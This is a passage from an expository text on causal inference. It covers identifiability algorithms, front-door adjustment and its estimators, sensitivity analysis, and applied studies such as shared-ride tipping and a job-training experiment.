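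Shpitser and Pearl's 2006 paper misstated the hedge criterion in one corollary, although the algorithm was correct. According to the corollary, a hedge for any subset of the treatments would make their joint effect unidentifiable. Shpitser (2023), in *When does the ID algorithm fail?*, gives a counterexample that Ema Perkovic had pointed out to him. It is a causal diagram with two treatments in which the effect of setting both is identifiable, but the effect of setting only the second is not. Under the correct criterion, an effect is unidentifiable exactly when there is a hedge for that effect itself.

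Shpitser also describes a newer version of the algorithm, which intervenes on variables one at a time. It can "fix" a variable if no path of double-headed arrows connects that variable to any of its descendants. To isolate cancer in the tar diagram, the algorithm can't fix smoking first, because cancer is a descendant of smoking and shares a hidden cause with it. But it can fix tar, which deletes the arrow from smoking to tar. Cancer is then no longer a descendant of smoking, so the algorithm can fix smoking too. Fixing a variable only deletes arrows, so it can't stop another variable from being fixed later. The algorithm therefore never has to backtrack, and its running time is a low-order polynomial in the size of the diagram.

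For a single treatment there is also a quick test, which Tian and Pearl proved in 2002. The effect of X on Y is identifiable if, in the diagram restricted to Y and its ancestors, no path of double-headed arrows connects X to any of its children. The tar diagram passes because smoking's only child is tar, and tar has no double-headed arrows. Tian and Shpitser note that the test covers both the back-door and front-door criteria, although some identifiable effects fail it.

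Checking each link in a diagram separately does not reliably show whether the total effect of X on Y is identifiable. Pearl gives an example in which the effects along the individual links are identifiable but the total effect is not. In some other diagrams, the total effect is identifiable even though the effect of one of Y's direct causes on Y is not.

### What to do when the algorithm fails

Software can run these checks automatically. *Identifying Causal Effects with the R Package causaleffect* (2018) describes a package that returns either a formula for the effect or a hedge, which shows which part of the diagram prevents the effect from being computed. The original algorithm returns only a pair of graphs from which one can construct the exact hedge. *What Should We Measure Next?* (2026) therefore defines a structure that one can build directly from this pair and that always contains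 a hedge. This structure is a starting point for finding new ways to identify the effect.

One option is to measure a mediator, such as tar. In the bow pattern, the hedge depends on the arrow X → Y. Measuring tar (M) replaces that arrow with X → M → Y, and the hedge disappears if tar meets the front-door conditions. Pearl points out that adding a measured mediator to an existing arrow can make an effect identifiable but never unidentifiable.

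Researchers can also run an experiment on a variable that is easier to control. Pearl's example is the effect of cholesterol on heart disease, where researchers can't set people's cholesterol directly but can assign them a diet. This works if diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and if the effect of cholesterol is identifiable once the experimenter controls diet. The second requirement fails if cholesterol and heart disease have a hidden common cause, unless the researchers can also measure a variable on the causal path between them.

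### Finding a front-door set in a large diagram

Researchers often want to know whether they can use front-door adjustment in particular, and which mediators they would need to measure. With 50 candidate variables, there are more than a quadrillion possible sets of mediators, too many to check one by one.

Jeong, Tian and Bareinboim give a faster method in *Finding and Listing Front-door Adjustment Sets*. The researcher specifies which variables the set may include, for example because they are cheap to measure, and which it must include. The algorithm then applies the three front-door conditions, starting with the second:

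1. Discard every candidate that has an open back-door path from X.
2. Discard every remaining candidate that would violate the condition that X blocks all back-door paths to Y.
3. Check whether the variables that are left intercept every directed path from X to Y.

If they do, they form a front-door set. Otherwise, no front-door set exists among the permitted variables, because a smaller set could not intercept more paths. The search also fails if it must discard a variable the researcher required.

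Wienöbst and colleagues (2022), in *Linear-Time Algorithms for Front-Door Adjustment in Causal Graphs*, gave the first algorithm that finds a front-door set in linear time, taking O(n + m) steps for a diagram with n variables and m arrows. To check for open back-door paths from X, the algorithm deletes the arrows out of X and runs an older algorithm called Bayes-Ball, which finds every variable that is still d-connected to X. It then keeps the candidates that Bayes-Ball didn't reach.

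A researcher whose search fails should still run the ID algorithm before giving up.

### When the diagram is uncertain

All of these methods assume that the causal diagram is correct. If it is wrong, a formula correctly derived from it can still give the wrong causal effect. Pearl called this the basic limitation of his approach, since observational studies usually can't test the assumptions in a diagram. The rules also require a diagram without cycles, so systems with feedback loops need further theory.

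A researcher who is unsure about an arrow can include it and see whether the effect is still identifiable. Adding arrows never makes an unidentifiable effect identifiable, and a formula derived with the extra arrow remains valid without it. Including the arrow is therefore safer than leaving it out, although with too many arrows nothing is identifiable.

Another approach is to learn as much as possible about the diagram from the data. But even unlimited observational data usually can't determine the whole diagram. For example, X → M → Y, X ← M ← Y and X ← M → Y all imply that X and Y are independent given M, and imply no other independences. Diagrams that imply the same independences form an equivalence class. A partial ancestral graph represents a whole class, allowing for hidden common causes, and shows which features all the diagrams in the class share.

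In *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2019), Jaber, Zhang and Bareinboim studied which effects are identifiable when a researcher knows only this graph. An effect is then identifiable only if every diagram in the class gives the same answer. In the example above, X affects Y in the first diagram but not in the other two, so the effect is not identifiable from the class.

This approach doesn't work for the tar example either. The tar diagram implies no independences among smoking, tar and cancer, so its equivalence class includes diagrams in which smoking also causes cancer directly.

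Even with the right diagram, the formulas assume that P(m | x) and P(y | m, x) are known exactly, but a real study has to estimate them from a limited number of people. Pearl described deriving a formula as only a first step, after which researchers still need confidence intervals and significance tests.

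## Estimating the effect from a finite sample

If X, M and Y take only a few values, researchers can estimate the probabilities in the front-door formula by counting. If the relationships are linear, two regressions are enough. Researchers need more flexible models when there are many measured covariates or the mediator can take many values. Putting estimates from these models directly into the formula usually gives a biased answer, but researchers can correct the bias.

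### Counting

The plug-in estimator replaces each probability in the formula with the matching proportion in the sample. If a study of 1,000 people reproduced Pearl's smoking table exactly, the estimate would again be −4.5 percentage points, with a standard error of about 3.5 points. The 95% confidence interval would run from about −11 to +2 points, so the study could not rule out that smoking is harmful. The 25 non-smokers with tar and the 25 smokers without it would contribute about 92% of the estimate's variance. The study would need about 2,300 people for the interval to exclude zero.

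### Two regressions

In a linear model, the front-door estimate is the product of the two regression coefficients described earlier, a and b. Its standard error is approximately √(a² SE(b)² + b² SE(a)²).

*The Paper of How* (Bellemare and Bloem, 2020) tests this estimator on 100,000 simulated observations with a true effect of 0.250. Regressing Y on X alone gave 0.454. The two front-door regressions, which don't use the confounder, gave 0.254 with a standard error of 0.002. A regression that controlled for the confounder gave 0.252 with a standard error of 0.004. So front-door adjustment can be precise. In this simulation, M varied a great deal for reasons unrelated to X, whereas in Pearl's table it hardly does.

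The product is reliable only if both relationships are linear. If tar did more harm to smokers than to non-smokers, for example, a single coefficient for tar would average the two effects with weights that depend on how much tar varies in each group, whereas the front-door formula weights them by each group's share of the population.

### Do shared rides reduce tips?

The published version of that work, *The Paper of How* (Bellemare, Bloem and Wexler, 2024), applies the two regressions to 95.67 million Uber and Lyft rides in Chicago in 2019. Passengers could get a cheaper ride by agreeing to share the car with a stranger. They tipped on 8.7% of these rides, compared with 20.4% of ordinary ones. But frugal people are more likely to choose the cheaper service and less likely to tip, and the data don't include a measure of frugality.

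X is whether the passenger agreed to share a ride, the mediator M is whether they actually shared one, and Y is whether they tipped. The app found a match for 70% of those who agreed, and the match depended on who else nearby was going the same way.

Positivity fails in these data because nobody who ordered a private ride ever had to share one. The study can therefore estimate only the effect of treatment on the treated, which here is the effect of agreeing to share on the people who agreed. Estimating it requires data only on those people. Of them, 8.6% tipped when they were matched with another passenger and 9.2% tipped when they rode alone. Multiplying the difference by the 70% chance of a match gives an effect of about −0.4 percentage points, compared with a raw gap of −11.7 points.

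Matches are more common at busy times and places, which may also affect tips, so Bellemare and colleagues controlled for the fare and for every combination of origin, destination and two-hour period in the year. With these controls, regressing tipping on agreement gave an effect of −6.3 points. In the front-door regressions, agreeing raised the chance of sharing by 67.7 points and sharing lowered the chance of a tip by 1.15 points, for an effect of −0.8 points. So most of the gap in tipping comes from who chooses shared rides. The estimates for the size of the tip, and for the tip as a fraction of the fare, shrank by similar proportions. When the researchers left agreement out of the second front-door regression, the result moved most of the way back to the naive estimate.

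With this many rides, sampling error is negligible, so the result depends on the assumptions. The weakest is probably full mediation. Many people tip a percentage of the fare, so a discount could reduce tips even if nobody else got into the car. The researchers argue that the fare influences the passenger's choice rather than resulting from it, and that controlling for it introduces little bias. They also report that their overall conclusion is the same when they drop the fare from the regressions. But the fare depends partly on which service the passenger chooses, so the estimate arguably omits an effect that agreeing to share has on tips through the price.

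### Why accurate models are not enough

Most studies also measure some common causes of X, M and Y, such as age. Call these covariates C. The front-door formula then applies among people with the same covariates, and the researcher averages over them:

E(Y | do(x)) = Σ_c P(c) Σ_m P(m | x, c) Σ_x′ E(Y | m, x′, c) P(x′ | c)

With ten covariates, most combinations of their values would contain few people or none, so counting no longer works. The researcher instead fits three models: an outcome model for E(Y | m, x′, c), a mediator model for P(m | x, c) and a treatment model for P(x′ | c).

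Machine-learning methods such as random forests can fit these models without assuming the shape of each relationship. However, they smooth their predictions to keep them stable, and the amount of smoothing that best predicts individual cases is usually too much for estimating an average. Their errors tend to shrink more slowly than 1/√n, where n is the sample size, while the usual confidence interval shrinks at the rate 1/√n. In a large study, the interval can therefore be narrow and still miss the true effect.

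The remedy uses the influence function, which measures how much the answer would change if the population contained slightly more people like a given person. Its average over the population is zero if the fitted models are correct; otherwise, it is the plug-in estimator's error with the sign reversed, apart from a remainder. Researchers can remove the leading part of the error by estimating this average from the sample and adding it to the plug-in estimate.

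The remainder is small because it consists of products of errors. For the front-door formula, it is at most proportional to the mediator model's error times the sum of the other two models' errors. With 10,000 people and an error of about 0.1 in each model, the products are about 0.01, the same order as 1/√n. Guo, Benkeser and Nabi (2023), in *Flexible Nonparametric Inference for Causal Effects under the Front-Door Model*, prove that, under some technical conditions, the remainder shrinks faster than 1/√n if each error shrinks faster than n^(−1/4). Some machine-learning methods can achieve this. Researchers also often use cross-fitting, in which they fit the models on one part of the data and evaluate the correction on another, rotating the parts, so that overfitting doesn't distort the result.

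### The correction, term by term

Fulcher, Shpitser and colleagues (2017), in *Robust inference on population indirect causal effects*, derived the influence function for the front-door formula. To write it down, we need three averages of the outcome model:

- h(m, c) = Σ_x′ E(Y | m, x′, c) P(x′ | c) is the inner sum of the formula, the expected outcome if someone set the mediator to m.
- g(x′, c) = Σ_m E(Y | m, x′, c) P(m | x, c) is the expected outcome among people who chose x′, if their mediator had the distribution it would have under do(x).
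- θ(c) = Σ_m h(m, c) P(m | x, c) is the plug-in answer for people with covariates c.

The correction for a person with observed values X, M, Y and C is the sum of three terms:

1. [P(M | x, C) / P(M | X, C)] × [Y − E(Y | M, X, C)]
2. [1 if X = x, otherwise 0] / P(x | C) × [h(M, C) − θ(C)]
3. g(X, C) − θ(C)

The first term corrects the outcome model using the gap between each person's actual and predicted outcomes. The gap gets more weight if the person's mediator value would be more common under do(x) than it is among people who had the same treatment as that person. The second term corrects the mediator model using only people who had treatment x. If their mediators lead to worse outcomes than the model predicted, the estimate shifts toward worse outcomes. The third term corrects the treatment model by comparing people's actual treatments with the predicted ones.

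The influence function has a fourth term, θ(C) minus the overall estimate, which averages to zero for the plug-in estimator. It still affects the confidence interval, because the standard error is the standard deviation of the sum of all four terms, divided by √n.

Pearl's table illustrates the correction. Suppose the outcome model leaves out tar and predicts a cancer rate of 85.25% for every smoker and 9.75% for every non-smoker. The plug-in estimate of the cancer rate is then 47.5% under both do(smoke) and do(not smoke), so smoking appears to have no effect.

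For do(smoke), the first term gives smokers a weight of 1, and their prediction errors cancel out. Non-smokers with tar have a weight of 0.95/0.05 = 19, because tar would be 19 times as common among them if they smoked. They make up 2.5% of the population and their cancer rate is 4.75 points below the prediction, so they contribute 0.025 × 19 × (−4.75) ≈ −2.26 points. Non-smokers without tar contribute about +0.01. The other two terms average zero in this example. The corrected estimate is 47.5 − 2.25 = 45.25%, which is the true value. The same calculation for do(not smoke) gives the correct 49.75%.

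The estimate is consistent, meaning that it converges to the true value as the sample grows, if either the mediator model is right or the outcome and treatment models are both right. This property is called double robustness. Here the outcome model was wrong but the mediator model was right, so the estimate is still consistent.

Fulcher and colleagues compared the plug-in and doubly robust estimators on 10,000 simulated datasets of 1,000 people each. When they misspecified the outcome and treatment models, the plug-in estimate was off by 31% of the true effect, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect only 23% of the time. When they misspecified the mediator model instead, its bias was 88% and its coverage was 12%. The doubly robust estimator had a bias below 1% in both cases, with 94% and 95% coverage. When every model was correct, it was slightly less precise, with a variance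 of 0.56 compared with 0.50 for the plug-in.

Double robustness doesn't protect against a wrong causal diagram, since all three models can fit perfectly and the estimate can still be biased.

### One-step and targeted estimators

The one-step estimator adds the average correction to the plug-in estimate. It is simple, but it can produce impossible answers, such as a probability above 1. It is also unstable if a few people have very large weights, as the non-smokers with tar do.

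A targeted estimator adjusts the fitted models until the average correction is approximately zero and then puts them back into the formula. For a mediator with two values, the procedure of Guo and colleagues goes as follows:

1. Fit the three models by any method.
2. Refit the treatment model by logistic regression, starting from its current predictions and adding one variable, g(1, C) − g(0, C). The new coefficient makes the average of the third correction term zero.
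3. Refit the mediator model in the same way. The added variable is the difference between h(1, C) and h(0, C), divided by the probability of treatment x.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, because each update changes the variable that the other one uses.
5. Shift the outcome model's predictions by a constant, chosen by a regression with the weights from the first correction term.
6. Calculate the front-door formula with the updated models.

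One-step and targeted estimators agree in very large samples. With suitable outcome models, a targeted estimate stays within the range of possible values because it is computed directly from the front-door formula.

### Mediators with many possible values

Tar is a quantity rather than a yes-or-no variable, and a study might measure it along with several kinds of lung damage. The mediator model would then have to describe the joint distribution of several continuous variables for each treatment and each set of covariate values, which is hard to estimate well. Guo and colleagues avoid estimating this distribution, because the estimator needs it for only two purposes.

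A regression can directly estimate the average over the mediator in θ(c). The researcher calculates h(M, C) for each person and regresses it on C among people with treatment x. The predictions estimate θ(C). Two similar regressions give g.

The other purpose is the weight in the first correction term, which is a ratio of two densities. By Bayes' theorem,

P(m | x, c) / P(m | x′, c) = [P(x | m, c) / P(x′ | m, c)] × [P(x′ | c) / P(x | c)]

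The right-hand side contains only probabilities of treatment, so two ordinary classifiers can estimate it. One predicts the treatment from the covariates and the other from the covariates and the mediator. In Pearl's table, smokers make up 95% of people with tar and half of everyone, so the weight for a non-smoker with tar is (0.95/0.05) × (0.5/0.5) = 19, as before.

This version is slightly less robust than the one with an explicit mediator density, where a correct mediator model was enough by itself. It is consistent if the treatment model is correct and either the outcome model or the classifier that uses the mediator is also correct. It is also consistent if the outcome model and the regressions for θ and g are correct. At least one of the outcome and treatment models must therefore be correct. Estimating the density ratio directly, without classifiers, avoids this restriction.

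### How the estimators perform

Guo and colleagues compared the estimators in simulations where the covariate almost determined the treatment for some people. They generated 1,000 datasets for each setting. The table shows how much the estimates varied and how often the 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect. For the two continuous mediators, the results are from the version that uses classifiers.

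| Mediator | People | Standard deviation, one-step | Standard deviation, targeted | Coverage, one-step | Coverage, targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 500 | 0.418 | 0.078 | 95.4% | 91.2% |
| Binary | 2,000 | 0.114 | 0.039 | 96.2% | 94.1% |
| Two continuous | 500 | 1.447 | 0.495 | 97.7% | 98.5% |
| Two continuous | 2,000 | 0.489 | 0.276 | 97.4% | 98.6% |

The one-step and targeted estimators usually had little bias, but the targeted ones varied much less. Their confidence intervals for the binary mediator were somewhat too narrow in the smaller samples. With two continuous mediators and 500 people, estimating the density ratio directly was less stable than using classifiers. The direct method gave standard deviations of 5.096 for the one-step estimator and 0.610 for the targeted one.

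Another simulation compared Super Learner, which combines several machine-learning methods, with simple regressions that left out important interactions. With a continuous mediator and the simple regressions, the targeted estimator with classifiers had a bias of about −0.08 at every sample size. Its coverage fell from 85.5% with 500 people to 60.4% with 2,000, because the intervals narrowed around the wrong value. With Super Learner, the bias shrank from −0.016 to −0.005, and coverage was about 92% at both sizes. For a binary mediator, coverage with Super Learner was only 89.7% even with 2,000 people. Cross-fitting made little further difference.

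### Mobile stroke units

Guo and colleagues also applied these methods to a study of mobile stroke units in Berlin. These ambulances can give eligible patients clot-dissolving drugs before they reach hospital. The study was not randomised, and nobody recorded how emergency crews decided whether to wait for a mobile unit. Piccininni and colleagues had therefore used the front-door formula on the same data in 2023, dividing the time until treatment into a few categories.

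The new analysis kept the exact times. It covered 768 patients, of whom 588 received care from a mobile unit. The two parts of the mediator were whether the patient received the drug and how long after dispatch. The outcome was disability after three months, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death). The covariates were blood pressure and stroke severity.

The targeted estimate of mobile units' effect on the average score was −0.074 points (95% confidence interval −0.464 to 0.315), and the one-step estimate was −0.079. These results are compatible with a useful benefit, no effect or some harm. Under mobile care, an estimated 29% of patients would have no symptoms and 9% would die, close to the 30% and 9% in the earlier analysis by Piccininni and colleagues. The comparison between types of care also assumes full mediation, meaning that mobile units help only through faster or more frequent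 drug treatment. This assumption would fail if, for example, their crews also chose better hospitals.

### When the treatment also acts directly

If a gas in smoke damages the lungs without leaving tar, the total effect of smoking is not identifiable. But Fulcher and colleagues showed that the front-door formula can still have a causal meaning. It gives the average outcome if everyone kept their own treatment but had the mediator value they would have had under treatment x. Subtracting this from the actual average outcome gives the population intervention indirect effect:

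E(Y) − E[Y(X, M(x))]

Here M(x) is the mediator value a person would have under do(x), and Y(X, M(x)) is the outcome they would have with that mediator value and the treatment they actually received.

In Pearl's table, 47.5% of the population has cancer, and the formula gives 49.75% for do(not smoke), so the indirect effect is −2.25 points. If the gas exists, giving everyone the tar they would have as non-smokers, while leaving their smoking and its gas unchanged, would raise the cancer rate by 2.25 points. Without the gas, the cancer rate would rise by the same amount if nobody smoked. The indirect effect is half of the earlier −4.5 points because only half the population smokes.

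This reading still requires that there be no hidden confounding of X with M or of M with Y, but it replaces full mediation with another assumption. Among people with the same treatment and covariates, the outcome a person would have at a given mediator level must be independent of the mediator level they would have had under x. This is a cross-world assumption, because it combines a person's outcome under their actual treatment with their mediator under a different one. No experiment can test it directly, since nobody receives both treatments at once. It follows from the diagram if the structural equations have independent disturbances, as in the first section, but it fails if X affects a common cause of M and Y. For example, smoking might reduce exercise, which might affect both tar and cancer.

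Fulcher and colleagues used this result to study 4,102 pregnant women in Zanzibar. A mobile app assigned each woman's pregnancy a risk category (X) and recommended an amount to save for the delivery (M). Y was the amount she actually saved. Poverty could affect both risk and savings, and being at high risk could affect savings directly. But the app calculated its recommendation from the risk category and the recommended place of delivery, so after adjusting for district there was less reason to suspect hidden causes of M.

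On average, the women saved $14.09. The recommendations for high-risk women raised this average by an estimated $0.22 using the plug-in estimator (confidence interval $0.15 to $0.30) and $0.14 using the doubly robust estimator (−$0.03 to $0.32). The researchers concluded that the recommendations had an effect, partly because a test found no significant difference between the estimators. This is weak evidence of an effect, since the doubly robust estimator's interval includes zero.

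The indirect reading also suits a study by Inoue, Ritz and Arah (2022) of chronic pain (X), opioid prescriptions (M) and death from any cause (Y). Chronic pain could also shorten life in other ways, for instance by making people less active, so an effect through prescriptions is easier to defend than a total effect. The indirect reading would still require that no unmeasured illness makes people more likely both to receive opioids and to die.

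### Treatments that change over time

Many treatments continue for months, and the mediator changes along with them. In 2013, Sjölander and Bellocco extended the front-door criterion to this case. Each treatment must affect the outcome only through mediators measured after it, and the hidden confounder must not directly affect any of the mediators. Leaving out covariates, the formula for two periods is:

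E(Y | do(x₁, x₂)) = Σ_m₁,m₂ P(m₁ | x₁) P(m₂ | x₁, x₂, m₁) Σ_x₁′,x₂′ E(Y | x₁′, x₂′, m₁, m₂) P(x₁′) P(x₂′ | x₁′, m₁)

As before, the inner sum runs over the treatments people might have chosen for themselves. With a binary treatment, the number of possible treatment histories doubles with each period.

*Nonparametric efficient estimation of the longitudinal front-door functional* (Breum, Rytgaard and colleagues, 2026) derives one-step and targeted estimators for this formula. The correction now has separate mediator and treatment terms for each period. Weights from successive periods multiply, so positivity problems can accumulate. In simulations with two periods, both estimators had little bias when some of the models were misspecified, but more when all of them were. The targeted estimator had the lower mean squared error. In theory, the usual confidence intervals are unreliable when any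 model is wrong, but in these simulations their coverage stayed close to 95% unless all the models were wrong.

They applied the method to a trial in which researchers had assigned 640 infants either to eat peanuts or to avoid them. Some families did not follow the assignment, for mostly unknown reasons, so the treatment was reported consumption of more than 3 grams a week in each period. The mediators were levels of three types of peanut antibody at 12, 30 and 60 months, and the outcome was peanut allergy at 60 months. The targeted estimate was that high rather than low consumption throughout reduced the risk of allergy by 7.8 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 10.2. The one-step estimate was 8.1 points.

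Breum and colleagues think peanuts probably affect allergy entirely through the immune system, but the three antibodies may not capture the whole immune response. Peanut residue in the home could affect both the antibodies and the allergy. Either problem could bias the estimate, and the confidence interval does not account for that bias.

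## Testing the front-door assumptions and gauging the bias when they fail

If a front-door condition fails, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias. Researchers can often work out the direction of the bias and sometimes its size. They can also partly test the conditions if they have data on one additional suitable variable.

### A direct effect of X on Y

Suppose that in a linear model X raises M by 0.5 per unit, M raises Y by 0.4 per unit, and X also raises Y directly by 0.1 per unit. The total effect of X on Y is 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.30. The front-door method multiplies 0.5 by 0.4 and returns 0.20. It misses the direct effect because it discards the coefficient on X in the regression of Y on M and X.

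When this is the only violation, the error in a linear model is always the negative of the direct effect, so the estimate is too low when the direct effect is positive and too high when it is negative. A negative direct effect may also give the estimate the wrong sign. With a direct effect of −0.3, for example, the total effect would be −0.10, but the method would still return 0.20.

Regressing Y on X alone is biased instead by the confounding between X and Y. If that confounding adds 0.5, the plain regression gives 0.80, which is much further from 0.30 than the front-door estimate is. If it adds only 0.05, the plain regression gives 0.35 and is closer than the front-door estimate. Front-door adjustment is more accurate here only if the direct effect is smaller than the confounding.

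Measuring the mediator badly has a similar effect, because a noisy measurement misses some of the effect that passes through M. Thoemmes and Kim (2023) derive the resulting bias in *Bias and Sensitivity Analyses for Linear Front-Door Models*. By their formula, if X and M have a correlation of 0.5 and a fifth of the variance in the measured mediator is noise, the front-door estimate is 25% too small. Noise in X instead leaves part of the confounding between M and Y in place, because adjusting for a poor measurement of X doesn't fully remove it.

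Detecting a direct effect would require changing X while holding M fixed, for example in a trial of cigarettes that leave no tar.

### A confounded mediator

Now suppose there is no direct effect, but the hidden variable U also affects the mediator a little:

X = U + e₁

M = 0.5X + 0.2U + e₂

Y = 0.4M + U + e₃

U and the noise terms are independent, each with a variance of 1. The true effect is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20. Regressing M on X gives 0.60 instead of 0.50, because high values of X tend to come with high values of U. Regressing Y on M and X gives a coefficient of about 0.50 on M instead of 0.40, because M is still correlated with U after adjusting for X. The front-door estimate is the product, about 0.30. This is 50% too high, but closer to the true effect than the 0.74 from a plain regression of Y on X.

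Thoemmes and Kim give a general formula for linear models in which every variable has a variance of 1. Let a be the effect of X on M, b the effect of M on Y, and d the direct effect. Write c_XY, c_XM and c_MY for the covariance that hidden common causes add to each pair, and r = a + c_XM for the correlation between X and M. Then:

Bias of plain regression = c_XY + b c_XM

Bias of front-door = b c_XM + r (c_MY − c_XY c_XM) / (1 − r²) − d

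The confounding between X and Y, which front-door adjustment is supposed to remove, still biases the estimate through the product c_XY c_XM. X is a collider between the hidden causes it shares with M and those it shares with Y, so adjusting for X makes the two sets of causes correlated. If X and M share no hidden causes, the product is zero and the confounding between X and Y doesn't bias the estimate.

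When X largely determines M, the denominator is small and the bias grows. With c_MY = 0.1 and no other violation, the bias is about 0.07 if r is 0.5, but 0.47 if r is 0.9. A mediator that closely follows the treatment therefore makes the estimate less precise and more sensitive to hidden confounding.

To compare the front-door estimate with plain regression, Thoemmes and Kim varied all the coefficients over a grid from −0.9 to 0.9. With every kind of violation allowed, the front-door estimate was at least as accurate in only 27% of cases. Ruling out a direct effect raised this to 67%, and also ruling out confounding between M and Y raised it to 90%. The grid counts implausible combinations of coefficients as often as plausible ones, so these percentages are not the odds for a real study. They do suggest that full mediation is the assumption to worry about most.

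A researcher who can't rule out a violation can calculate how large it would have to be to change the conclusion. Thoemmes and Kim did this for 935 Korean students, with confidence in mathematics as X, weekly hours of study as M and a mathematics test score as Y. The plain regression gave an effect of 0.297 standard deviations and the front-door method gave 0.075. A hidden covariance of about 0.1 between hours and scores would be enough to make the front-door estimate statistically insignificant. That is a small amount, given that conscientious students probably study more and score higher.

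Their analysis of full mediation is less convincing. They report that the estimate would stay significant unless a hidden positive direct effect exceeded 0.455. But by their own bias formula the total effect is 0.075 + d, where d is the direct effect, so a positive d makes the true effect larger, and a d of only −0.075 would cancel it. Confidence might well improve scores directly, by making students less anxious during the test. If so, 0.075 is at best the part of the effect that comes from studying more.

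### Combinations that never occur

If some combination of X and M never occurs, the formula is undefined, but software may still return an estimate because a fitted regression extrapolates to the missing combination. The resulting error can go in either direction. For example, a sample might match Pearl's smoking table except that it has no non-smokers with tar. Smokers' cancer rate is 5 points lower with tar than without it. A regression that assumes the same difference among non-smokers would subtract 5 points from the 10% rate of non-smokers without tar and predict 5% for the missing group. Smoking would then appear to reduce the risk by 0.95 × 5 = 4.75 points, close to the true 4.5 points in Pearl's table. But the same sample could also occur if the missing group's true rate were 15%, in which case smoking would have no effect.

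Positivity is the only condition researchers can check directly. With a few categories, they can count the cases in each cell, but violations are harder to find when there are many covariates because they may affect only a small subgroup.

*The positivity assumption in causal mediation analyses?* describes an algorithm that searches for such subgroups. It grows regression trees that predict the treatment from the covariates, and then trees that predict a given mediator value separately for each treatment. The two sets of trees correspond to the front-door formula's requirements that every treatment occurs in each group and that every mediator value occurs under each treatment. The algorithm flags any sizeable subgroup in which the share of people with the relevant treatment or mediator value is below 5/(√n ln n), where n is the total number of people analysed.

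The worked example uses 6,224 university students, with childhood exposure to violence as the treatment and religious involvement as the mediator. The algorithm found no problem with the treatment, but it flagged 14 subgroups in which high religious involvement was too rare. In one, only 2% of 57 students were highly religious, just under the threshold of 2.1%. Nothing about the students' backgrounds prevented them from being religious, so these gaps more likely arose by chance, and a method that extrapolates well may be good enough. If a subgroup could not have a particular treatment or mediator value, the researcher would have to change the population or the question.

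A study can pass the check and still give an imprecise estimate. The earlier hypothetical study of 1,000 people would pass, since 5% of its non-smokers have tar, above the 3.6% threshold, but its confidence interval includes zero.

Researchers sometimes replace the missing data with an assumption. In *Addressing an extreme positivity violation to distinguish the causal effects of surgery*, Pitts, Guo and colleagues (2025) ask whether anaesthesia during pregnancy affects children's later behaviour. Their records cover about 16.8 million deliveries, but no mother had general anaesthesia without surgery, so the data alone cannot separate the effect of anaesthesia from that of surgery. They assume that surgery affects behaviour only through measured complications, such as infection and preterm birth, and that anaesthesia does not affect those complications. Under these assumptions, the effect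 of anaesthesia alone is identifiable. They call the assumptions strong and do not claim to have fully solved the problem.

### A comparison with a randomised job-training study

The best way to judge an observational method is to compare it with an experiment on the same question, as Adam Glynn and Konstantin Kashin did for front-door adjustment. In *Front-Door Versus Back-Door Adjustment With Unmeasured Confounding* (2018), they derive bias formulas for front-door and back-door adjustment and argue that the front-door version can be useful even when its assumptions fail. In *Front-door Difference-in-Differences Estimators*, they restate the formulas for the effect on people who received the treatment and add a way to correct the bias.

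The data come from the National JTPA Study, an evaluation of an American job-training programme with a randomised control group. X is signing up, M is turning up for the training, and Y is earnings over the next 18 months. Of the adult men who signed up and were accepted, 42.7% never enrolled. The front-door estimate uses only men who signed up. It takes the difference in earnings between those who enrolled and those who didn't, and multiplies it by the 57.3% enrolment rate.

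Without covariates, their bias formula simplifies to:

Bias = P(M = 1 | X = 1) × S − D

S is how much more the men who enrolled would have earned than the no-shows if none of them had signed up. D is the average effect of signing up on the no-shows, and it is probably small because signing up does little for someone who never attends. S is the bigger concern, because the men who enrolled are probably more diligent than the no-shows. If S were $500, the estimate would be about $287 too high.

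The front-door estimate for adult men was $1,375. This was somewhat above the experimental result, as expected if S is positive, but within the experiment's 95% confidence interval. Glynn and Kashin corrected for S by subtracting the gap in earnings between the two groups at the start of the programme, which lowered the estimate to $1,345, slightly closer to the experimental result. The correction removes the bias only if that gap would have stayed the same without the training.

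For men who were or had been married, the front-door estimates were closer to the experimental result than those from ordinary regression, which used eligible men who had not taken part as controls. This was true for every set of covariates tried. The regression estimates were too low when the covariates excluded earlier earnings and too high when they included them.

This result is encouraging, but it comes from one programme, and falling within a confidence interval is a fairly lenient test. The same paper has an example where the uncorrected method fails. Glynn and Kashin asked whether early in-person voting in Florida raised 2008 turnout among people who had voted early in 2006. The mediator was voting early in 2008. Everyone who votes early has voted, but those who don't vote early include people who stay at home, so the front-door estimates were implausibly large. To correct them, they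 subtracted a scaled estimate for a comparison group of people who had voted by absentee ballot in 2006 and would probably have voted in 2008 even without the early option. The corrected effects were small and positive. Most of the initial estimate was therefore bias, and the corrected estimate depends on the choice of comparison group.

### Using a fourth variable to test the conditions

We can't test the front-door assumptions with data on smoking, tar and cancer alone, because the front-door diagram implies no independences among them. We can test them with a fourth variable, which Bhattacharya and Nabi (2022) call an anchor and label Z in *On Testability of the Front-Door Model via Verma Constraints*.

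Two hypothetical towns illustrate how an anchor works. Their residents have the same genes, but cigarettes are cheaper in one town, so 80% of its residents smoke, compared with 20% in the other. If the front-door conditions hold, the inner sum of the front-door formula, calculated separately for each town, gives the cancer rate that town would have if everyone had tar, and the two rates should be equal. But if a gas in the smoke adds 10 percentage points to smokers' risk, the calculated rate will be 6 points higher in the town with more smokers, because the share of residents who inhale the gas is 60 percentage points higher there.

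In general, the conditions imply that

Σ_x′ P(y | m, x′, z) P(x′ | z)

is the same for every value of z, provided that Z affects Y only through X and M and shares no hidden causes with Y. This is a Verma constraint, which means an independence that appears only after an intervention, here do(m). An ordinary test of independence would miss it. Z and U both affect X, so among people with the same smoking status and the same tar, the town still carries information about genes and therefore about cancer.

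A valid anchor Z must not be an effect of X. It must correlate with X, and with Y among people who have the same X and M. Bhattacharya and Nabi proved that if the constraint holds for such a variable, the effect of X is identifiable, as long as M is a mediator and the constraint doesn't hold merely because effects happen to cancel out. But the constraint can fail even when the front-door conditions hold, if Z also affects Y directly. Guo and colleagues suggest using an earlier measurement of the mediator as the anchor, such as antibody levels before a vaccination.

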